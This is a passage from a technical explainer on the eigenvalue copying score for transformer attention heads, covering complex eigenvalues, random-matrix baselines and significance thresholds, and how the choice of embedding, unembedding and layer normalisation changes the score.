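The ratio is the best of the three because it changes gradually as a head shifts from copying to succession and is barely affected by eigenvalues close to zero. But it isn't the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive, whether measured by count or by absolute value. For the weekday head that promotes a day and its successor equally, the ratio is 0.779. All seven eigenvalues have a positive real part, but only one is real and positive, and it accounts for 22% of the total absolute value. The conversion that works for real eigenvalues,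 (1 + score)/2, gives 0.89, which matches none of these figures. A paper that reports a "fraction of positive eigenvalues" of 0.78 could therefore mislead readers about the spectrum.

### Complex eigenvalues in a model that picks out a name

Adhikari gives a rare example of a trained head with few enough eigenvalues to discuss one by one. The single-head model failed to identify the name that appeared only once, so Adhikari also trained a one-layer model with two heads. It has no MLPs or layer normalisation, its residual stream is 8 numbers wide and each head is 4 wide, so each head has at most four nonzero eigenvalues. Each sequence consists of a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model has to answer. Six names allow 60 such sequences, and the model learned the task perfectly after training on batches that each contained all 60.

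At the marker, one head attends about equally to the first two names. Adhikari compared the head's output with the directions of the correct and incorrect names and found it closest to their sum. The eigenvalues of this additive head's OV matrix are all positive, so the head scores 1, and Adhikari describes it as a copying head.

The other head attends to the repeated name and to the name that appears once. Its output lies closest to the difference between the correct name and the incorrect one, though it also points partly along their sum. Adding the two heads' outputs therefore strengthens the correct name and cancels the incorrect one. Half of this contrastive head's OV eigenvalues are positive and the other half form a complex pair with a negative real part, which gives it a score of 0.55.

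The 0.55 is not the positive share of the contrastive head's eigenvalues. By count, that share is 50%. By size, we can find limits for it. If the positive eigenvalues make up a share q of the total absolute value, and the pair has the angle θ, then

q + (1 − q) cos θ = 0.55

The cosine lies between −1 and 0, so q lies between 55% and about 78%. The share by size would be 55% only if the pair lay exactly on the vertical axis, and Adhikari reports that it doesn't.

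In Adhikari's interpretation, the contrastive head copies a token in some dimensions and rotates and inverts it in others, which amounts to subtracting from the other name's logit. The geometry is consistent with copying in some dimensions and inverting in others, since an eigenvalue pair with a negative real part has an angle of more than 90°, and whatever the head reads in that plane comes out pointing partly backwards. But it doesn't follow from the eigenvalues that the head subtracts from the other name's logit. The same OV matrix acts on both names, and nothing in it marks one of them as the wrong answer, so the head can treat them differently only if its attention to them differs. The comparison with the names' directions is much better evidence that the head subtracts the incorrect name.

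Adhikari applies the same formula to the query-key matrices, where a positive eigenvalue means that tokens tend to attend to tokens like themselves. For the additive head, the reported eigenvalues are −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. The pair has an absolute value of √(2.3² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.80, so the score is

(−5.2 + 2.3 + 2.3) / (5.2 + 2.80 + 2.80) = −0.6 / 10.8 ≈ −0.06

which agrees with the published value. A matrix of rank 4 would have a fourth eigenvalue. It would have to be real, because it has no partner, and close to zero, because otherwise the score would not come out right.

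The score is near zero because the real parts of the eigenvalues nearly cancel. Adhikari explains it as a balance between the suppressing effect of the negative eigenvalue and the amplifying effect of the rotation, but the rotation barely affects the score. If we drop the imaginary parts and use 2.3 twice, the score is −0.6/9.8, which also rounds to −0.06.

### What a score near zero can mean

A near-zero score can therefore come from rotation, as in the weekday head, or from positive and negative eigenvalues that balance, as in an antonym head. If attending to "hot" promotes "cold" and vice versa, the matrix for the two words has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1, for the vector (1, 1), which represents what the words have in common, and −1, for the vector (1, −1), which represents the contrast between them. These cancel, so the score is 0 even though the head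 specifically promotes each word's antonym.

*Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* tested attention heads in trained models on 54 pairs of opposites. In Pythia-1b, the best head gave the opposite the highest logit for just over 60% of the words. Eleven of the 13 models tested appeared to have such a head. The largest eigenvalues of these heads were almost always negative and nearly real, and in Pythia-1b their absolute values were close to 1. This suggests that the heads flip certain directions without stretching them, but an experiment that manipulated those directions to confirm this was inconclusive.

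A simple swap would have positive and negative eigenvalues of equal size, so it doesn't explain why negative ones predominate. The heads may also suppress the word they attend to, as a head in the larger Pythia-2.8b appears to do. If attending to "hot" adds 1 to the logit of "cold" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "hot", and attending to "cold" does the same with the two words switched, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −1.5 and the score is −0.5.

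One can distinguish rotation from balanced signs by plotting the eigenvalues in the complex plane, or by replacing each real part in the score's numerator with its absolute value. The modified score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are real, regardless of their signs. It is 0.64 for the weekday shift and 0.91 for Adhikari's query-key matrix, which confirms that the matrix's original score of −0.06 comes mostly from cancellation between positive and negative real parts.

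Neither method can show whether a rotation is meaningful. Renaming the tokens reorders the rows and columns of M in the same way, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. A head that promotes the next day of the week therefore has the same eigenvalues as one that promotes the previous day, or one that goes through all seven days in any other order before repeating, such as Monday to Thursday to Tuesday and so on. Telling these heads apart requires looking at which tokens each column of M promotes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they counted successors.

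A score near zero can also mean the head has learned no relation between the tokens it reads and those it promotes. The eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to fall evenly on both sides of zero, and many are complex. Its score moves towards 0 because positive and negative real parts cancel, and because imaginary parts add to the eigenvalues' magnitudes but not to their sum.

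## Scores of random and trained heads

To tell whether a score of 0.1 or 0.3 is high, we need to know what an untrained head would score. Before training, W_V and W_O contain random numbers, and the head's eigenvalues closely resemble those of a type of random matrix that mathematicians have studied since the 1960s.

### Eigenvalues of a random matrix

A real Ginibre matrix is a square matrix whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its size n corresponds to the width of the head, because the score is computed from the d_head × d_head matrix BA. The scale of the entries doesn't affect the score, so we can give them a variance of 1/n. For large n, the eigenvalues then fill the disc of radius 1 around zero almost evenly.

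Changing the sign of every entry in a random matrix gives an equally likely matrix and changes the sign of every eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are therefore distributed symmetrically about zero, and the score averages exactly 0.

Most of the eigenvalues are complex, but more lie exactly on the real line than an even spread over the disc would produce. *Central limit theorems for the real eigenvalues of large Gaussian random matrices* (2015) recounts that Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved in 1994 that the average number of real eigenvalues is close to √(2n/π). For n = 64, that is six or seven, and the variance formula in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) gives a standard deviation of about two. *A geometrical triumvirate of real random matrices* (2012) plots the eigenvalues of fifty 75 × 75 matrices. *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?* calls the typical picture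 "Saturn-like", with the disc as the planet and the crowded real line as its ring.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the copying statistic as the number of positive real eigenvalues, rather than as a ratio. A random head of width 64 has only about three such eigenvalues, so the baseline for this count is about 3, not 32.

This comparison also works for weights that aren't Gaussian. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves that random matrices with entries of 1 or −1 have the same proportion of real eigenvalues as Gaussian matrices in the limit. Ten years earlier, it was still an open problem to show that such a matrix usually has at least two real eigenvalues.

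### How far chance moves the score

Random heads have an average score of 0, but any single head's score will differ from 0. We can use the two sums in the score to estimate the typical difference.

The numerator is the trace, the sum of n independent diagonal entries, each with variance 1/n. The trace therefore has variance n · 1/n = 1 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the head's width.

The denominator is n times the average absolute value of an eigenvalue. A thin ring of radius r in the unit disc contains a share 2r dr of the area, so the average distance from the centre is

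∫₀¹ r · 2r dr = 2/3

and the denominator is about 2n/3. It varies little from one random matrix to the next, so we can treat it as fixed:

standard deviation of the score ≈ 1 / (2n/3) = 1.5/n

This is 0.023 for a head of width 64 and 0.012 for one of width 128.

The scores of random heads vary little because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another. They cover the disc more evenly than independent points would, so their real parts cancel almost completely. If a head's 64 eigenvalues were 32 conjugate pairs placed independently in the disc, the standard deviation of the scores would be much larger, at 0.13.

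### From one Gaussian matrix to an attention head

A head's weights form a product of matrices rather than a single Gaussian matrix. Leaving out the embedding and unembedding for now, BA is W_V W_O, and each entry is the dot product of a row of W_V and a column of W_O. In GPT-2 Small, that dot product is a sum of 768 products of independent random numbers, so it is close to normally distributed. The entries are uncorrelated with each other, though not fully independent.

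The approximation is good because the residual stream is much wider than the head. If the two were equally wide, W_V and W_O would be square, and their product would differ noticeably from a Ginibre matrix. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (2017) shows that a product of m square Gaussian matrices of size n has about √(2nm/π) real eigenvalues. For two matrices of size 64, that is about nine, compared with six or seven for a single matrix. The eigenvalues are also closer to zero. When the trace is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is 1/2 instead of 2/3, so the score's spread rises to 2/n, or 0.031. *Real Eigenvalues of Asymmetric Wishart Matrices* (2025) proves that the number of real eigenvalues of a product of rectangular matrices depends on the matrices' proportions. With GPT-2 Small's ratio of twelve to one, the spread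 is 0.024, almost the same as for a single matrix.

For the full circuit, BA = W_V (W_E W_U) W_O. The W_E W_U in the middle makes little difference at initialisation. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, W_E W_U starts out close to a multiple of the identity, so it barely affects the score. Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the full OV circuits in their randomly initialised models appeared to follow the Ginibre distribution.

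However, training changes W_E W_U. In models with a wide residual stream, Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. A few strong directions can then dominate BA, making the score of a random head vary as much as the score of a much narrower head. If eight equally strong directions accounted for all of BA, the spread would be about 1.5/8, or 0.19.

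### A control with the trained embeddings

The safest yardstick is therefore a simulation that keeps the trained W_E and W_U and replaces only the head's own matrices with random ones:

```
K = W_E @ W_U                     # trained; d_model x d_model
for r in 1..R:
    V = gaussian(d_head, d_model)
    O = gaussian(d_model, d_head)
    eig = eigenvalues(V @ K @ O)
    null[r] = real(sum(eig)) / sum(abs(eig))

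p = (1 + count(null >= observed)) / (1 + R)
```

The result p estimates how often a random head would score at least as high as the observed one. The same simulated scores can be used for every head of the same width in the model. If the observed scores include a layer-normalisation gain, which differs by layer, the simulation must include the same gain and be repeated for each layer.

The threshold also has to account for the number of heads tested. Among 144 random heads, about seven will pass a test that a random head passes 5% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of heads. The table shows the resulting thresholds if the spread is 1.5/n. They may be higher with trained embeddings.

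| Head width | Standard deviation | Threshold for 1 head | For 144 heads | For 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.047 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The simulation needs at least 2,900 draws to resolve a probability as small as 0.05/144. Searching for negative copying heads as well doubles the number of tests.

Comparison with Gaussian matrices still makes a high score look too significant when a head puts nearly all its effect into a few directions. If the head writes along a single direction and M has one nonzero eigenvalue, the score is exactly 1 or −1, so a random head of this kind scores 1 half the time. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* describes OV matrices in the middle layer of its trained model that seem to write in only one direction and act much like a constant.

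For such heads, one can keep the trained W_V and W_O and insert a random rotation of the residual stream between W_V and K. This preserves how unevenly the head reads and writes but removes any learned match between what it reads and what it writes. The simulated scores still centre on zero, because a rotation and its negative are equally likely if we include reflections.

A control can also reveal patterns built into the architecture. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined the symmetric part of the query-key matrix (the average of the matrix and its transpose) for 9,512 heads in fourteen language models. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of this part were negative. An earlier researcher had found 33 negative values among the 64 largest in one GPT-2 head and suspected that they explained why the head suppresses attention to similar tokens.

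O'Desky proves that the even split follows from how attention heads are constructed. If x is a vector in the residual stream, with query q and key k, the symmetric part determines the product q · k, which we can write as

q · k = (|q + k|² − |q − k|²) / 4

The first term contributes d_head positive directions and the second contributes d_head negative ones, provided the queries and keys can vary independently. The same identity holds for W_OV, with W_Oᵀx and W_Vx in place of q and k. Symmetrizing an OV matrix therefore makes half of its nonzero eigenvalues negative for almost any head, including a good copying head. A random head would give the same count, which would show that the count doesn't distinguish copying heads from random ones.

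### How much copying a score implies

Passing the control shows only that the head isn't random, not that copying is the main thing it does. A simple model illustrates how much these two claims differ.

Suppose BA = cI + G, where I is the identity and G is a Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1/n. The head maps a vector x to a scaled copy, cx, plus an unrelated vector, Gx, that is about as long as x. The copy makes up c²/(1 + c²) of the output's squared length. Adding cI moves every eigenvalue to the right by c, so the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1 centred on c. The trace is about nc, and the score is c divided by the average distance from zero to a point in this disc.

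| c | Copied share of the squared length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.97 |

For a head of width 64, a score of 0.15 is more than six standard deviations above chance, yet 99% of the head's output is unrelated to its input. At 0.08, the threshold for 144 heads, only about 0.3% of the output is copied from the input. The score is sensitive because the trace adds a small consistent effect over all 64 dimensions while the unrelated parts cancel.

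The table suggests that a score has to be well above 0.5 before copying can account for a large part of what a head does. The character-level model's copying head, which scores 0.615, would have a copied share of 19% if it were a copy plus Gaussian noise. Real heads don't have this form, so the table can't reliably convert their scores into copied shares.

The idealised weekday head scores 0, like a random head, although it has plainly learned something. Its eigenvalues lie on a circle, while a random head's fill a disc, so its structure is visible in the full spectrum but not in the score.

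### The one-layer and two-layer models of 2021

When Elhage and colleagues plotted the scores of the twelve heads in a one-layer model, ten appeared to be copying to a significant degree. Chance can't easily explain this. Even if we count only the signs of the scores, ten or more of twelve random heads would have positive scores just 2% of the time.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives two reasons for treating positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying. The first is that random matrices are unlikely to have such eigenvalues, which supports only the claim that the heads aren't random. The second is that the scores agreed with direct inspection of the expanded matrices, where tokens mostly raised their own logits. The claim that the ten heads copy depends on this second reason.

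In a two-layer model, they used the score to test their explanation of induction heads, including how such a head finds the right token to copy. Finding it takes two heads. A first-layer head writes information about each token into the position after it, and the induction head uses this information to form its keys, an arrangement called K-composition. Multiplying the matrices along this path gives another token-to-token matrix:

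W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E

The primes mark the first-layer head's matrices. Each entry of this matrix measures how strongly a given current token attends to a position preceded by a particular token. Positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to attend to positions just after their own earlier occurrences, so the copying formula becomes a matching score.

In a plot of every head's matching score against its copying score, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are highly positive. This is a stricter test than either score alone, since a random head has only a one in four chance of being positive on both.

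Elhage and colleagues noted that this might be circular, because they had chosen these heads for their unusually strong K-composition and then examined a matrix that contains the same K-composition. They answered that strong K-composition gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, and that the selection did not require positive OV circuits either.

The answer is sound for signs. They had measured K-composition with the Frobenius norm, which is the same for a matrix and its negative, whereas the two have opposite scores. The bug in their norm calculation doesn't change this, because the norm still ignores sign when the factors are reordered. The selection could still have favoured heads with large eigenvalues. They had also already seen these heads attend to the right tokens in text and in repeated random sequences. The plot is therefore best understood as confirming a proposed mechanism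 in heads already known to behave like induction heads, not as an independent way of discovering them.

### Combining the score with attention patterns

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) also paired the copying score with a matching score, but they measured matching by running the model. Their input was a sequence of 100 common English tokens in random order, repeated once, with an end-of-text token in front. A head's matching score is the share of its total attention that goes to tokens directly following an earlier occurrence of the current token. The copying score is the eigenvalue ratio for the full OV matrix.

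They calculated both scores for GPT-2 Small, eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The calculation took ten minutes for Llama3-8B. Their criterion for an induction head was a large matching score and a positive copying score. They then compared the heads' attention with a model of how people recall lists of words, in which remembering one word tends to bring back its neighbours, especially the next one. Heads that met both conditions tended to fit the memory model better.

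A threshold of zero is very lenient because half of all random heads pass it. In a model with 144 heads, about 72 would pass before training. Identifying induction heads here therefore depends almost entirely on the matching score. Among heads that attend to the right token, the sign of the copying score still helps separate those that promote the token from those that suppress it.

Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model. This usually harmed the models' ability to use earlier context more than removing the same number of random heads did. But they chose these heads by their attention alone, and some weren't induction heads, so the result provides little evidence about whether a positive copying score predicts copying.

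Olsson and colleagues measured copying from activations too, and checked those measurements against the weight matrices.

### Negative copying in a model of recurrences

The model in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* has three layers with eight heads each. Its inputs are vectors of 40 numbers instead of tokens, and each head is 64 wide, so the full OV matrix has at most 40 nonzero eigenvalues. Scores for random heads of this shape would have a spread of roughly 0.04 to 0.05.

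The negative copying heads are in the last layer (the paper counts from zero, so it calls this layer the second). Their direct contributions to the output point away from the correct next vector, which supports describing them as negative. The researchers suggest that the first layer overshoots by adding a multiple of the previous vector, and that the last layer corrects this by subtracting similar vectors.

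They also tested the attention half of this explanation by intervention. In five of the last-layer heads, they replaced the query-key matrix with a low-rank approximation of the identity, which makes each position attend to vectors similar to its own. The model's error stayed at 0.0001, which is good evidence that the original heads attend to similar vectors too. The evidence that the heads subtract those vectors comes from the scores, the resemblance of the OV matrices to a negative identity matrix, and the output contributions, which all agree.

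The first layer is harder to test using the matrices alone. Its OV matrices don't look like copying matrices, but their combined effect on the vectors that actually occur in the residual stream is close to multiplying them by a number between 2.1 and 2.5. The fit was much better for these vectors (R² = 0.83) than for random ones (0.60). About 84% of what the heads write lies outside the space the embedding uses, which makes the copying hard to see in the whole matrix.

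Negative eigenvalues don't always mean that a head suppresses predictions. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_OV that attend mainly to the current token. Such a head may be deleting information from the residual stream to make room for something else.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Adhikari used the score for heads only four numbers wide, where chance affects it much more. The estimate of 1.5/n is crude for such small matrices, but with a residual stream of width 8 it suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. The contrastive head's OV score of 0.55 and query-key score of −0.65 are both less than two standard deviations from zero.

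Adhikari points out that random matrices typically have symmetric eigenvalue distributions and takes the asymmetry of the trained heads as further evidence of their specialised roles. But the symmetry holds for the average over many random matrices, and the eigenvalues of a single random matrix with only four of them will usually be asymmetric.

Even the additive head's perfect score isn't overwhelming evidence by itself. According to a formula in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues*, the eigenvalues of an n × n Gaussian matrix are all real with probability 2^(−n(n−1)/4), which is one in eight for n = 4. The probability that all four are positive is at most half that. For n = 64, the formula gives 2^−1008, so finding only real eigenvalues would practically rule out chance. The case for the two heads' roles in this small model therefore depends on the direct analysis of their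 outputs.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, November 2026) uses the eigenvalues of attention heads without calculating the copying score. Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level transformers with 24 heads each, trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so the full OV matrix was unavailable, and asked Claude to find the copying heads without running the networks. In all 15 runs, Claude computed the eigenvalues or singular values of the heads' query-key and OV products. It also compared the links between heads with those between random matrices.

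To check the answers, Kundu ran the complete models on repeated random characters and measured how much each head attended to the character after the current character's earlier occurrence. One head in each model scored above the chosen threshold of 0.3. Claude named that head every time, and every head it named scored higher than every head it left out. But for the Python and English models, it usually also named heads that scored only 0.03 to 0.19.

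Claude ranked the heads well but often set the cutoff between copying heads and other heads too low. The measurement covered only attention, so a head could fall below the threshold and still have an OV circuit that copies.

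## Choosing the embedding

A head's copying score can change sign when we compute it with a different embedding and unembedding, so two people can correctly score the same head and disagree about whether it copies.

### The matrix between the embedding and the unembedding

The small matrix BA equals W_V G W_O, where G is the d_model by d_model product that all the heads share:

G = W_E W_U = Σ_j e_j u_jᵀ

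Here e_j is token j's embedding, a column of W_E, and u_jᵀ is the token's row of W_U. The vocabulary affects the score only through this sum.

G takes a vector that the head has written to the residual stream, computes the resulting change in every token's logit, and sums the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those changes. If the head copies, what W_V reads from this sum resembles what it read originally.

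Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a head has W_OV = diag(1, −0.5). The head copies the first dimension and reverses the second at half strength. Its score computed from W_OV alone is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3. If the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the unembedding uses the same vectors, then G = diag(1, 4), the eigenvalues become 1 and −2, and the score becomes (1 − 2)/(1 + 2) = −1/3.

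Both scores are correct. The first weights the two dimensions equally, while the second gives the second dimension four times the weight because its token has a longer embedding. Replacing that token with four tokens at (0, 1) would have the same effect, so a dimension also gains weight when more tokens have embeddings along it.

In this example, G changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not their signs. This is always true if W_OV is symmetric and G is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. But W_OV is rarely symmetric in trained heads, and without that symmetry the signs can change too. If W_OV has the rows (4, −2) and (3, −1), its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and it gets the maximum score of 1. With G = diag(1, 4), the eigenvalues become ±2.8i and the score drops to 0.

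The main choices of G are:

| Choice | G | What counts as copying |
|---|---|---|
| W_OV alone | identity | The head writes the direction it reads |
| Raw embedding | W_E W_U | Attending to a token raises its own logit |
| Effective embedding | the same, with W_E replaced by each token's vector after the first MLP | The same, starting from what later heads actually read |
| Chosen or weighted tokens | W_E D W_U, where D is a diagonal matrix of weights | The same, for the tokens that matter most |
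| Learned features | input feature vectors times matching output feature vectors | A feature promotes its partner |

### Changes that leave the score alone

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes. One can rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model will behave as before. The score is unaffected by rotations and by any other invertible change of basis. If we replace every vector x in the stream with Sx, then W_E and W_O gain a factor S on the left, while W_V and W_U gain a factor S⁻¹ on the right. The new factors cancel:

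(W_V S⁻¹)(S W_E)(W_U S⁻¹)(S W_O) = W_V G W_O

They also cancel in W_V W_O, so the score from W_OV alone is just as stable.

Changing the basis inside the head multiplies W_V by R on the left and W_O by R⁻¹ on the right. This turns BA into R BA R⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so the score doesn't change. Doubling a token's embedding and halving its unembedding doesn't change the score either, because e_j u_jᵀ, and therefore G, stays the same. Changing only one side, for example by replacing W_E with an effective embedding while keeping W_U, generally does change the score.

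### W_OV alone, and tied embeddings

Using W_OV alone makes sense for heads in the middle of a model, which may neither read tokens nor write predictions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where eigenvalues are informative without a vocabulary. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. The eigenvalues of the query-key matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K are mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second, which agrees with what the researchers found by examining learned features. But this result is about where heads attend, and the eigenvalues of W_OV could be less informative.

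Whether copying a vector also copies a token depends on how the model's embedding and unembedding are related. Some models, including GPT-2, tie them, which means W_U is the transpose of W_E. Then G = W_E W_Eᵀ, and for any vector x,

xᵀ G x = Σ_j (e_j · x)²

This is never negative, so G can stretch directions but not reverse them. A head that copied the stream exactly would raise each token's own logit by the squared length of its embedding.

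The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, which skips every layer, has the same effect on the current token, so in a tied model it favours repeating that token. McDougall and colleagues suggest that heads with negative scores might form partly to cancel this. However, they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models with untied embeddings, so tying can't be the whole explanation.

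In a model with untied embeddings, copying a vector can be completely different from copying a token. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path W_U W_E often represents which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If a head copied the residual stream exactly, attending to "Barack" would therefore promote "Obama". The head would score 1 on W_OV alone, even though it doesn't copy tokens.

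The full matrix M can also have a high score when W_OV has none. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and unembeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1). A head that moves the first dimension into the second raises each token's own logit and lowers the other's. M scores 1, but both eigenvalues of W_OV are zero, so W_OV alone has no score. The embeddings and unembeddings in this example share no dimensions. In real models they share some but not all, as Elhage and colleagues found by analysing the two together.

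### Dominant directions

A few strong directions in G can determine the score. The most obvious candidate is the average embedding. Let μ be the average of the e_j, ν the average of the u_j, and n the number of tokens. Then

G = n μ νᵀ + Σ_j (e_j − μ)(u_j − ν)ᵀ

The first term has rank one, so by itself it gives W_V G W_O at most one nonzero eigenvalue, n νᵀ W_OV μ. Because of the factor n, this eigenvalue can be far larger than the rest. Suppose it is 30, while the other eigenvalues sum to 0 and their absolute values sum to 10. The score is then 30/40 = 0.75. If the large eigenvalue were −30, the score would be −0.75. In both cases, the score mostly reflects how the head acts on the part all embeddings share, which is unrelated to copying particular tokens.

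We can remove the first term by subtracting ν from every row of W_U. This correction stops a head from scoring well by raising all logits equally. It also makes the average embedding irrelevant, because the centred rows of W_U sum to zero and cancel any component that all the embeddings share.

Other strong directions can remain, such as one that separates common tokens from rare ones. To test whether a score depends on them, one can remove the largest singular directions of G one at a time and recompute the score. A random control with the same G shows how much these directions make scores vary by chance.

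### Layer normalisation

Before a layer reads a vector from the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the average and multiplying by the gains are linear operations, so we can fold them into the matrices that follow. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the average, Γ the diagonal matrix of gains before the head's layer, and Γ_f the one before the unembedding. The score should then use the eigenvalues of

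W_V Γ C W_E W_U Γ_f C W_O

and the score from W_OV alone should use those of W_V Γ C W_O. Leaving out the gains can change the result. In the example with W_OV = diag(1, −0.5), a gain of 4 on the second dimension would flip the sign just as the two tokens did.

TransformerLens folds the gains (fold_ln) and centres the weights (center_writing_weights) by default. These settings preserve the model's predictions but change its matrices, so a score computed from the original weight files can differ from one computed with the library.

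"Centring" is ambiguous here. The setting center_writing_weights makes the d_model entries of each embedding average zero. It doesn't make the embeddings average zero across the vocabulary, so it doesn't remove μ. Another setting, center_unembed, subtracts the average row of W_U.

The division by the standard deviation cannot be folded in because it depends on the text. The first attention layer is an exception in models that keep position information out of the stream. The stream there contains only the token's embedding, so one can normalise every column of W_E in advance, as Elhage and colleagues note.

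Normalising the embeddings changes how much each token counts. In a tied model, a token with an embedding half as long as another's contributes a quarter as much to G without normalisation, and half as much with it. McDougall and colleagues report that function words such as "the" and "of" tend to have shorter embeddings than average in GPT-2 Small. A score computed from the raw embeddings therefore gives these very common words less weight than they have after the head's layer normalises its input.

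The biases don't enter the score, but they matter when comparing a head's effects with the model's logits. In GPT-2 Small, folding the final layer normalisation produces a fixed bias for each token, which mostly depends on how common the token is. The TransformerLens notebook calculates that this bias alone makes " John" about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary".

### Two scores for the heads of GPT-2 Small

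The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* computes one copying score from W_OV alone and another from the full matrix. It loads GPT-2 Small with the default settings, so both scores use folded and centred weights. Its example of a high score on W_OV alone is head 11 in layer 11, counting from zero. The two scores are closely correlated, except for the "weird outlier heads" that the notebook's author couldn't explain.

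Tied embeddings probably explain much of the correlation. In GPT-2, G mostly stretches directions without reversing them, so a head that writes back what it reads tends to get high scores on both. The correlation could be much weaker in a model with untied embeddings.

The outliers could have at least two causes. A head might copy some directions and reverse others, like the head with W_OV = diag(1, −0.5), so its score would depend on how G weights them. In that case, removing the strongest directions of G should bring the two scores closer together. A head might also write mostly to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so the full score would describe only a small part of its output. Its effect on the logits would then be small relative to the size of the vectors it writes.

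### Adding the first MLP to the embedding

The raw embedding is the right input for a head in the first layer. Heads in later layers read a stream that also contains the outputs of earlier layers, and in GPT-2 Small the first MLP's output matters most. McDougall and colleagues ran the model on 3,000 documents and subtracted the raw embedding from the stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The model's average loss (lower is better) fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers evidently don't need the raw embedding.

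Tying the embedding and unembedding is a plausible reason. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_E is symmetric, so the direct path adds as much to the logit for "Barack" after "Obama" as to the logit for "Obama" after "Barack". Predicting text well requires one vector for a token the model has read and a different one for a token it is about to predict, and the first MLP can supply the vector for the token it has read.

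McDougall and colleagues therefore use an effective embedding, which they compute by passing each token's embedding through the first MLP with attention switched off. The MLP's nonlinearity doesn't complicate the score, because we compute one vector per token and replace W_E with a matrix that has these vectors as its columns.

Researchers define the effective embedding in different ways:

- McDougall and colleagues use only the MLP's output in their formula.
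- *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) adds the MLP's output to the raw embedding.
- *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) takes the stream after the first MLP at the positions of names, for a copy score based on logits.

GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, and including it may change the MLP's output. Even with tied embeddings, G may no longer be symmetric and may have negative eigenvalues.

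The effective embedding is especially important for heads that use information the MLP computes. *Successor Heads* (2023) found neurons in the first MLP of Pythia-1.4B that respond to numbers according to their last digit. Several of these were among the sixteen neurons most important to the head that promotes the next number. A matrix that starts from the raw embedding omits these neurons' contribution. In their survey, Ferrando and colleagues give the eigenvalue statistic with the raw embedding, but use the first MLP's output for successor heads and copy suppression heads.

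The first MLP doesn't help in every model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) applied it in models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-3.1 families, except Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without it. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* also justifies its choice of embedding by its better results. Choosing an embedding this way is reasonable when looking for interpretable heads, but it is a problem when testing whether a head copies, because anyone who tries several embeddings and reports the one with the clearest result will overestimate copying. An experiment like subtracting W_E is a better way to choose, because its outcome doesn't depend on any head's score.

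### Choosing and weighting tokens

Every vocabulary entry counts in G, even GPT-2's control characters and the token " RandomRedditor". To reduce the influence of such rare tokens, we can give each token a weight p_j and use G = Σ_j p_j e_j u_jᵀ. The numerator of the score then becomes a weighted average of the self-logits. With weights that sum to 1, the calculation is:

```
# W_V, W_O, W_U: layer normalisation already folded in
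E = W_E                        # or the effective embedding
U = W_U - p @ W_U              # subtract the weighted average row
G = E @ diag(p) @ U            # d_model x d_model
eig = eigenvalues(W_V @ G @ W_O)
score = real(sum(eig)) / sum(abs(eig))
```

The average row must use the same weights as G. Otherwise, part of the average embedding remains and can dominate the score again.

Weighting tokens by frequency can change the result considerably. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small lowers the logits of most tokens it attends to, but "of", "that", "the", "in" and "to" are among those it suppresses least. These words make up a large share of ordinary text, so frequency weights would make the head look less suppressive than equal weights do. But a word's frequency doesn't show how often the head attends to it. Ideally, each token would be weighted by how much attention it receives from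 the head, which requires running the model.

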